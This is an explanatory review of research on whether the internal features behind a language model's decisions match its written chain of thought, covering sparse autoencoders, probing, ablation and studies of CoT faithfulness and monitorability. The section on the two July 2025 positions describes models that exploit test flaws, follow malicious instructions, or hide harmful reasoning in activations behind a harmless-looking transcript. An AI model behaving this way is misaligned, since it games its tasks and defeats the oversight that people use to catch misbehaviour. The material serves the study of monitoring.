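# Why the internal features that drive a language model's decisions do not map stably onto its written chain of thought

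## What a mapping from internal features to written reasoning would have to do

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought or written reasoning, before it gives its final answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 6 and 8 cm, it will typically write that it needs the third side, use Pythagoras' theorem to get 10 cm, and add the three sides to get 24 cm. Most readers will take these steps as an account of how the model reached its answer.

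Researchers can also study the computation directly by changing some of the numbers inside a model as it runs and seeing whether its answer changes. This lets them find internal features that affect the answer. These features are patterns in the numbers that stand for something, such as "Texas" or "the answer is yes". They often do not match the written steps. A feature can drive a decision for which the text gives another reason, a written step can have no effect on the answer, and a match that holds on one kind of question can fail on another. This matters because AI companies use written reasoning to check that their agents are not doing anything unauthorised.

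### How a model produces text

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 36 layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

Each layer first uses attention to mix information between positions, then transforms each position separately. Attention is the only operation that makes one token's activation depend on another's (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026). The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each activation. It compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values.

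One trip through all the layers is a forward pass. It ends in a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then draws one token according to those probabilities (this is sampling), appends it to the sequence, and runs the next forward pass. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the sequence of tokens so far, M is one forward pass together with its random draw, and ⊕ means appending. The chain of thought and the final answer come out of the same loop. Because of the draw, one prompt can produce different reasoning on different runs, and sometimes a different answer.

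### Two routes from the prompt to the answer

If the forward pass over a word of the prompt computes something useful by layer 20, that result can reach the final answer in two ways.

One way a model can carry an intermediate result forward is through the text. The result influences which token the program samples, the token joins the sequence, and the next forward pass takes it in at layer 1. In the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, this is the only way for information to get from a later layer back to an earlier one (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). A long enough calculation in which each step depends on the one before must therefore pass through the text at some point. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single token carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers in the activation behind it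 can hold.

The other route bypasses the text. The model stores the keys and values of every past token in the KV cache, and attention at later positions reads them directly. So the result from layer 20 is available from layer 21 upward at every later position, including the one that produces the answer, whether or not the text mentions it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw the two routes as prompt → text → answer and prompt → answer, and treat the second as the shortcut that makes written reasoning misleading.

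A model's stored states for a piece of text can carry information that the text itself does not. *MEMENTO* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B to reason in blocks, write a short summary after each block, and then drop the block from view. The model computed each summary's stored states while the block was still visible. When the researchers discarded those states and recomputed them from the prompt and the summaries alone, without changing the summaries' wording, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. They also planted a random five-digit passcode in a block and tried to read it back from the stored states of the next summary, whose text had nothing to do with the passcode. They recovered 65% of the digits in Qwen3-8B and 71% in the larger Qwen3-32B, where guessing would give 10%. From the summary after that, computed when the block was already gone,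 they still recovered 27% and 23%.

The 15-point drop shows that the states stored at a stretch of text can hold a good deal of information that the words there do not. It doesn't estimate how much information bypasses the text in general, because these models had special training and an ordinary model keeps access to its earlier text.

The second route consists of computation over the prompt and the earlier text that a human reader of the same tokens doesn't perform and can't see. This is consistent with the point, which Levy and colleagues insist on, that only the tokens persist from one forward pass to the next. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard, and who can add one word to the board each time. The person has to reread the whole board every round and redo any mental work that wasn't written down. The KV cache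 spares the model this repetition, but it contains nothing that the model couldn't recompute from the full sequence of tokens. In the *MEMENTO* experiment the full sequence was no longer there, which is why the stored states made such a difference.

The route that bypasses written tokens can carry only a limited amount of step-by-step work, because it leads only to later positions and higher layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the longest chain of elementary operations that avoids every readable token. Its upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest, and the length of the text hardly affects them.

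Other architectures can raise the limit. In September 2026, Kahn reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that part of OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a design that runs the same layers more than once. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. On that account, Astra still roughly fits the standard picture. Sheffield and colleagues worry more about designs that would feed internal states forward across an entire text, because those could raise the limit greatly.

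### Features, probes and interventions

A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something. Researchers look for features with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of these patterns, and attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations. For example, a researcher might collect activations from a thousand true and a thousand false statements, train a probe to tell them apart, and test it on new statements.

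A probe that passes such a test shows that the information can be read from the model, but not that the model uses it. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes. A probe may also have learned something other than what its maker intended. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses "truth" probes that failed on negated statements, which suggests that they had learned a property that merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

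To find out whether a feature matters, one has to change it. Steering adds a direction v to an activation h while the model runs, with a number α that sets the strength:

h' = h + αv

Ablation removes the direction. If v has length 1, the product h·v measures how much of h lies along v, and subtracting that amount leaves nothing there:

h' = h − (h·v)v

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both operations to directions associated with refusing a request. A feature is causal if changing it in this way alters the model's decision.

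*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the second step is necessary. The researchers had the open model DeepSeek-14B check 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They then trained probes to detect from its activations whether its written analysis contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a classifier given only the text did about as well. The researchers recorded the activations while the model had its own analysis as input, so the probes may have picked up only the text of that analysis.

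The researchers then set the activation along one probe's direction to its average value, a milder form of ablation. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while doing the same to random directions changed it in between 5 and 11. This is weak causal evidence, because chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty.

Earlier work had found that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to a feature's importance. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's representations and measured the effect on its behaviour, a method known as amnesic probing. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the task depended on it, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026)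 reports a recent case in BAGEL, a model that handles both images and text. A probe read the target information well, but removing the corresponding direction had no selective effect on behaviour, and neither did removing a larger group of directions. The paper attributes this to the information being entangled with the model's general abilities.

A third kind of intervention, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) took activations from single tokens of a written solution to a school mathematics problem and put them into a run where the model had to answer without writing any reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that such patching can recover the correct answer even when the written solution ended in a wrong one.

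Interventions can also mislead. Steering with a large α can push activations to values that never occur in normal use. The result then shows what the model can respond to, which may not be what produced its answer on an ordinary run. Ablation can miss a real cause if another pathway compensates for the removed feature. Calling a feature causal therefore always means it is causal under a particular intervention.

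### What a stable mapping requires

A mapping from features to written reasoning is a rule that pairs each feature with the statements that would report it: the "Texas" feature, say, with any sentence that gives Texas as a reason. For one feature and one run of the model, let C be the event that the feature is causal for the decision, and M the event that the written reasoning contains a matching statement. A good mapping needs both of these probabilities to be high:

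P(M | C), the chance that a causal feature gets a mention

P(C | M), the chance that a reason in the text corresponds to a causal feature

A written explanation can easily include all the real causes of a decision, or only real causes, but doing both is harder. If it lists every conceivable consideration, it will include the real causes, but readers won't be able to tell them from the considerations that had no effect. An explanation that gives one real reason and omits ten others contains nothing false, but a reader who relies on it will still mispredict the model.

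For the mapping to be stable, both rates have to stay high across prompts, repeated samples from one prompt, tasks and models. A high average is not enough. If the first rate were 95% on arithmetic and 30% on medical questions, the mean would be little help to someone reading a particular medical answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, describes faithfulness as depending on the combination of model, task and reasoning chain, and the differences can be large. Jia and colleagues looked at quiz questions on which an added hint had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. These figures are similar to P(M | C), but for a single kind of cause that the experimenters put in the prompt. A mapping tuned on the first model would miss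 nearly half the cases on the second.

The statements must also mean what they appear to mean. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that writes out the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 one at a time, computing each from the ones it has already written. A variant could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads, so its notes would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program could use these notes just as well, but anyone who took them at face value would be wrong about every number.

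The example shows that requiring a mapping is stricter than other standards for written reasoning. Jia and colleagues require that the text determine the answer, that the prompt add little information about the answer once the text is known, and that changing the text change the answer. The shifted notes would meet those requirements, but they fail as a mapping because no ordinary reading of them matches what the program computes. How close the two rates must be to 1 depends on what the reader wants to do with the text.

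### Faithfulness, monitorability and getting the answer right

Written reasoning can be good in three ways that people often confuse. It is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the answer. It is monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to infer specific facts about the model's behaviour. It is useful for accuracy if writing it makes the final answer more likely to be right.

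A quiz question in Li and colleagues' study shows how reasoning that is useful to a monitor can differ from reasoning that is faithful, and how both differ from a correct answer. The question is what Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem concerned. DeepSeek-14B correctly picks pilgrimages to religious centres, but switches to "the reconstruction of trade routes" when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours that option. Suppose the written reasoning mentioned the professor and then included two sentences on medieval commerce that had no effect on the choice. A monitor for answers swayed by authority would correctly flag this wrong answer, but the text would still be unfaithful because it presents the sentences on commerce as part of the reasoning behind the choice. If the professor had favoured the correct option, the answer would have been right, but the text would have been no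 more faithful.

Researchers also use different tests for faithfulness and monitorability. In the faithfulness test in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a second model receives the question, the written reasoning and the answer, and must predict what the first model will answer when the question changes slightly. In the monitorability test, something added to the prompt changes the answer, and a monitor must detect that influence from the written reasoning alone.

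Success on one measure is weak evidence of success on the other. In Li and colleagues' experiment with the professor, a monitor classified all 22 test cases correctly, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answer, so the written reasoning may have contributed nothing. Seven attempts to locate the mechanism inside the model by patching failed, so it remained unknown whether the text was faithful. In the security experiment, the problem was the monitor. A jury of three language models was given the code, the written analysis and the correct answer, and it gave exactly the right grade to 42% of the analyses. Giving every analysis the most common grade would have been right for 53%. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts such failures into two shortcomings of the text and one of the monitor: the text may lack the information, the text may contain it in a form that readers can't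 follow, or the monitor may misjudge text that states it clearly.

### Two positions from July 2025

The best-known sceptical paper and the best-known hopeful one appeared in the same month. They draw on much of the same evidence, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They set three conditions for calling it faithful. The steps must be sound reasoning. Each step must be causally relevant, so a step fails if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The reasoning must also be complete, meaning that it includes all the relevant causes, though this does not require a one-to-one match with the internal computation. Barez and colleagues find that current models often violate all three conditions.

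The first condition is debatable. Under it, an accurate report of bad reasoning would not count as faithful, even though someone debugging a model would want such a report. The other two conditions correspond fairly closely to the two rates, causal relevance to P(C | M) and completeness to P(M | C).

"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way of making a model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 16 of 42. The paper criticizes this practice, using the example of a model that reaches a diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification may help a doctor check the diagnosis, but it is a false account of what the model did and would hide any bias in the copied cases. The paper recommends that researchers keep using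 written reasoning to communicate, but stop offering it as an explanation unless someone has tested it causally.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept that written reasoning is incomplete but report that reading it catches misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. Models that exploit a flaw in a test or follow a malicious instruction have often written that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack". The paper gives two reasons to expect this. On hard enough tasks, a model needs the text as working memory because its architecture limits how much reasoning it can do in its activations alone. On easier tasks, models tend to write out their reasoning anyway, though Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency much less dependable. They also warn that the text can look harmless while the harmful reasoning takes place in the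 activations, so a clean transcript is weak evidence of safety when the task did not require writing.

The positions are compatible because they require different things of the two rates. An explanation of a decision needs both rates to be high for all the features that matter to it. A monitor needs only a high P(M | C), and only for a short list of features, such as an intention to deceive. A low P(C | M) only causes false alarms, and Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms is usable when it is easy to have the model try again. Evidence of unfaithfulness therefore supports much of Barez and colleagues' argument, but it weakens the case for monitoring only where it involves the behaviours on the list.

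The hopeful position is more vulnerable to changes in the models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI examined how well models reason without a chain of thought and how far they can control what they write in one. Better base models can do more without writing, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but Pachocki and colleagues conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. The 2025 paper, which Pachocki also signed, had already warned that as models do more complex reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will force them to write it down.

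## Finding the features that cause a decision, and why the list is not fixed

To compare a model's written reasoning with the causes of its answer, researchers need a list of those causes. They usually build one by breaking the activations into features, working out which features influenced which on a given prompt, and then changing some of them to see whether the answer changes. Each step involves choices, and repeating the work can give a different list.

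### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Individual neurons are poor units of analysis because each one typically responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts. It is a second, much smaller network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them.

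Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two halves as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)  (the encoder)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec  (the decoder)

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix, adds an offset, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero and leaves none negative. The output, z, has one number for each dictionary entry, which measures how active that entry is. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction, a column of W_dec, by that entry's number and adds the results to get ĥ, which should be close to h. In the paper's main experiment, on the small 2019 model GPT-2, each activation has 768 numbers and the dictionary has 16,384 entries, of which 64 are active at a time.

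Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows as z becomes less sparse, often the sum of its entries (an L1 penalty). α sets the trade-off between the two. The popular TopK design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

Nothing in this loss refers to meaning, or to what the model goes on to do with the activation. The labels come afterwards. Researchers collect the passages on which an entry is most active, and a person or another language model describes what they have in common. A common check is to see how well the description predicts whether the entry will be active on new passages. A label such as "Texas" is therefore a guess about a direction that training selected because it was useful for compression. (Some newer methods have a model describe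 an activation in words directly, without a dictionary.)

### From Dallas to Austin

A dictionary shows which features are active on a prompt, often a great many, but not how they produce the answer. An attribution graph is meant to show that. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model could have identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieved its capital, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

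Lindsey and colleagues first built a substitute for the model. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features across all layers, to reproduce the output of the neurons that follow attention in each layer. They kept the original model's attention weights on each prompt and treated them as fixed. The substitute never matches the original exactly, so for each prompt they added "error nodes" that make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size roughly indicates how much the graph leaves unexplained.

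The second step was to build the graph. Its nodes are the active features, and its edges show how strongly each feature raised or lowered the activation of others. The researchers removed nodes and edges that contributed little to the output, then grouped related features by hand. For the Dallas prompt, this left a "Dallas" group that promotes a "Texas" group, and a "capital" group that promotes a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin". A direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" operates alongside this two-step route.

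All of this describes the substitute model, so the third step was to intervene on the real one. The researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. The "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model produced words that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

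The last result is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the state on the way to the answer. If the model had written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", that sentence would have matched a causal feature but left out the shortcut. So even in this clean case, P(C | M), the chance that a stated reason is causal, would be higher than P(M | C), the chance that a causal feature is mentioned.

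Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The interventions also confirm less than they may seem to, because the method holds activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

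### The same data, a different dictionary

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers. If the features were properties of the model, those numbers should have little effect on which features the autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed.

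The order of a dictionary's entries is arbitrary, so entry 500 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to entry 500 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore used an algorithm that pairs each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other so that the average similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case.

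The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30%. The unshared fraction fell slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. A researcher who had trained only an autoencoder that lacked this feature might never have learned of it.

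Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they turned up in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, turning up in 5% or fewer. Gerasimov and colleagues found more stability than Paulo and Belrose did, probably because the models and dictionary sizes differ and because they compared only the decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass.

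The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable or unstable features from the reconstruction, with four times as many features in the unstable sets because these were active less often. Deleting the stable features did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, which more often stood for phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics.

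The unstable features don't recur individually, but as a group they span much the same region of the activation space in each run. Just as a flat field can be described using north and east or northeast and northwest, each run may describe that region with a different set of features. To test whether this could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation is possible, though not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

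Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in GPT-2, but the share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of the variation against 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. A more promising remedy is to pool the features from several runs, keep those that recur most, and briefly retrain. This gave a mostly stable dictionary that reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

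The features most likely to correspond to a stated reason are probably among the stable ones, which would help in mapping features to written reasoning. But Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance as an average over ordinary text. A feature that rarely matters can still decide a particular answer, and someone reading a chain of thought usually cares about just one answer.

Features need this kind of check even when their labels are good. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features could still get high label scores, but few were stable across seeds.

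### Features that split, merge and absorb one another

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives a list that is unique, complete, and made of features that can't be broken down further. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 entries, by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one.

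Some of the moved entries improved the reconstruction because they added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the 1,536-entry dictionary has an entry for the phrase "make sure" that has no counterpart in the 768-entry dictionary. Other entries made the reconstruction worse because they repeated, in a different form, what was already there. Often the larger dictionary had split a general feature into specific ones. In an earlier example that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

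Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can give each combination its own entry and activate only "blue square". The second description is sparser, so training favours it, even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

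To see how common such merging is, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from an average of about four simpler ones. For example, it split the entry for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. The decomposition is partial at best, since the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation. Even so, whether the model used "the Einstein feature" depends on which dictionary is meant.

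Splitting is fairly harmless as long as someone notices that "Texas" has become two features. Absorption is worse, because it leaves a feature that looks right but fails to activate on some of the words it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered it in *A is for Absorption* by having Google's Gemma-2-2B name the first letter of a word and looking in published dictionaries for the features that carried this information. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active there instead.

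Chanin and colleagues then ablated features one at a time on the word "short". Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. That effect was no longer significant when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature before ablating it. The "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

This happens because the loss function penalizes active dictionary entries. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short". Since "short" starts with S, the activation on that word contains a + b. A dictionary with the entries a and b needs both to reconstruct it, while one with the entries a and (a + b) needs only the second. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature implies another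 in this way, and they found it in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

This could easily distort a comparison with written reasoning. Suppose a model writes "short starts with S, so the answer is S", which may be an accurate report. A researcher relying on the feature labels would find that the "starts with S" feature was inactive and that a feature for the word "short" caused the answer. The researcher might well mark the sentence as unfaithful, even though the disagreement would come from the dictionary.

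Researchers can measure both effects. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by checking whether a small classifier for the first letter gets much better when it can use one more feature. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy, uses the same test and counts a rise of more than 0.03 in the classifier's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) as a split. This works for first letters because the correct label for every word is known, but no such labels exist for a feature like "the user seems to want a yes".

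### Context and backup pathways

Even with a fixed dictionary, what a feature does can depend on where it is active. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so "green" is a natural label. In one poem, it was active at the end of a line, before the model had written the next line, and represented a possible last word for that line. They then added this feature while the model was writing a different couplet, and suppressed the features for the words it might otherwise have ended on. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. A rule that paired this feature with statements about the colour green would be wrong in the poem, and a test at any other position would have missed its causal effect.

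The components that produce a behaviour can also vary within what people regard as a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) studies circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that reproduce some behaviour. Circuits found from different variants of one task can share few connections and perform poorly on each other's examples. A single circuit for the whole task may therefore average several mechanisms and describe none of them well.

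Backup pathways cause a different kind of error, in which ablation understates a component's contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensates. Suppose a component normally adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and after its removal a later layer adds 2 points more than usual. The measured effect is then 1 point instead of 3. If the later layer compensates fully, the measured effect is zero. Any list of causes based on ablation will therefore tend to omit the features with the best backups.

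The opposite error is also possible. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that altering a representation that normally has no influence on the output can activate a dormant pathway and change the output.

### Several circuits that fit equally well

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that better tools would remove most of these problems and leave one correct account of how a model reached its answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

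Méloux and colleagues tried both of the main ways of explaining a network. The first is to look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a given circuit had several consistent interpretations of which logical operation each neuron performed. The second is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. To test for a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and each passed with a perfect score in several different places in the network.

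This makes it hard to check a written explanation against the mechanism. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is true, but not both", or as "the first is true and the second isn't, or the other way round". If a network wrote down the first and both passed the test, then by that standard there would be no fact about which one it had used, and the researcher would have nothing to check the explanation against.

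It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. They are much larger, which leaves room for more rival explanations, but they also handle far more varied inputs, which should rule many out. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or allows people to control it, rather than requiring a unique one. Researchers who map features to written reasoning can do the same, and in practice they probably have to. Their claims then hold relative to a particular dictionary and test.

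### Swapping features between two kinds of prompt

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, applied these tools directly to chains of thought. They describe their work as the first causal study of faithfulness at the level of features. They tested two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset.

Each problem appeared in two forms. In the chain-of-thought form it followed three worked examples with step-by-step solutions, and in the plain form it stood alone. Chen and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token in layer 2 and trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each form. They then replaced K of the feature values from the plain run with the values from the chain-of-thought run, decoded the result back into an activation, and let the model continue. The outcome was the change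 in the log-probability of the correct answer:

Δ log P = log P_patched(answer) − log P_baseline(answer)

Top-K selected the K features whose values differed most between the two runs. Random-K, a control, selected K features at random.

Chen and colleagues report in the appendix to their preprint that the swap helped in the larger model. With a dictionary four times as wide as the activation, replacing two top features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5, and the gain fell to about 1.8 as more features were replaced. With a dictionary eight times as wide, the gain was over 3.2 for two features and settled at about 2.4 for more. If these are natural logarithms, a gain of 3.2 makes the correct answer about 25 times as likely. In the small model, the same swap lowered the log-probability by as much as 8 with the narrower dictionary, and the effect on single problems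 ranged from about −30 to +30.

Surprisingly, in the larger model, the random features used as a control often did better than the top ones. The paper reports a rise in the model's confidence from 1.2 to 4.3, apparently comparing the two. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features, so ranking features by how much they changed will miss it. If they are right, there is no short list of causes to map onto the sentences of a written solution.

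There are less interesting explanations, though. One is that the two runs may have used separately trained dictionaries. The paper's formula replaces values by position, so feature 17 from one run replaces feature 17 from the other, and in separately trained dictionaries those features are unrelated. Paulo and Belrose could match only 42% of features between dictionaries when the training data were identical, and here the data differed too. Chen and colleagues describe no matching step. If they used a different dictionary for each run, the swap put more or less arbitrary numbers into the plain run, and there would be no reason for top-K to beat random-K. But the paper refers at one point to "the SAE encoder", in the singular, so they may have encoded both runs with the same one, in which case this objection doesn't apply.

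It is also unclear how the random sets could have had such a large effect. For the larger model, a dictionary four times as wide as the activation has 10,240 entries. If 100 of them were active on a given problem, a random set of 20 would contain an active one only about a fifth of the time, and swapping inactive entries replaces zeros with zeros. The paper describes the random features in one place as sampled from the full dictionary and in another as sampled from those that the chain-of-thought prompt had activated. The second version would better explain the result. But part of the gain might come from the decoding step, since the patched run continues from the autoencoder's approximation of the activation. A run with K = 0, which decodes without swapping anything, would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report one.

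The experiment may also have little to do with written reasoning. The swap was made at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it transferred the effect of reading three worked examples. The plain prompt had no examples, not even ones with bare answers, so the difference could come from having seen the format. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't trace causes through the reasoning itself.

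The chain-of-thought prompt also made activations sparser in both models, and in the larger model it produced features that were easier to label. The difference in labeling is statistically significant but hardly matters, because the labels are very poor descriptions of the features either way. A label's score is the correlation between the activity it predicts and the real activity, and the average was 0.056 with the prompt's worked examples and −0.013 without them.

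Finally, the models are old and weak. Neither had any training in reasoning, and 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards. Two sizes also can't establish a trend, although the published version replaces the preprint's "scale threshold" with a more careful description of a contrast between two scales. The random-K result is weak evidence about how widely current reasoning models spread the information behind their answers, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment on one of them with a single shared dictionary.

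### When the test changes the mechanism

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, intervened on the written steps themselves in a newer model, OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers gave the model sums of two three-digit numbers and put its reasoning into a standard form, so that 111 + 435 becomes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They made 256 versions with different numbers.

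The basic test was to change one number and look at the next result. If the text reads "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =", a model that uses the written number should continue with 641, while a model that has the correct sum from elsewhere will write 541. The model followed the changed number 39.3% of the time on average across the tested steps, but only 21.1% of the time for this step. The usual interpretation is that the written step has little effect on what the model computes next.

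Kang and colleagues suspected that the change itself was affecting the outcome, and tested this in two ways. First they left the text unchanged and altered the activation at the number's position, one layer at a time. The model's result mostly matched the altered number when the change was made in roughly layers 5 to 19, and mostly stayed the same when it was made in earlier or later layers. One possible explanation is that the early layers detect an inconsistency in the text and the model then draws on other sources, while a change in the middle layers comes too late for that. Changes in the last layers may come after the result has already moved from that position to others.

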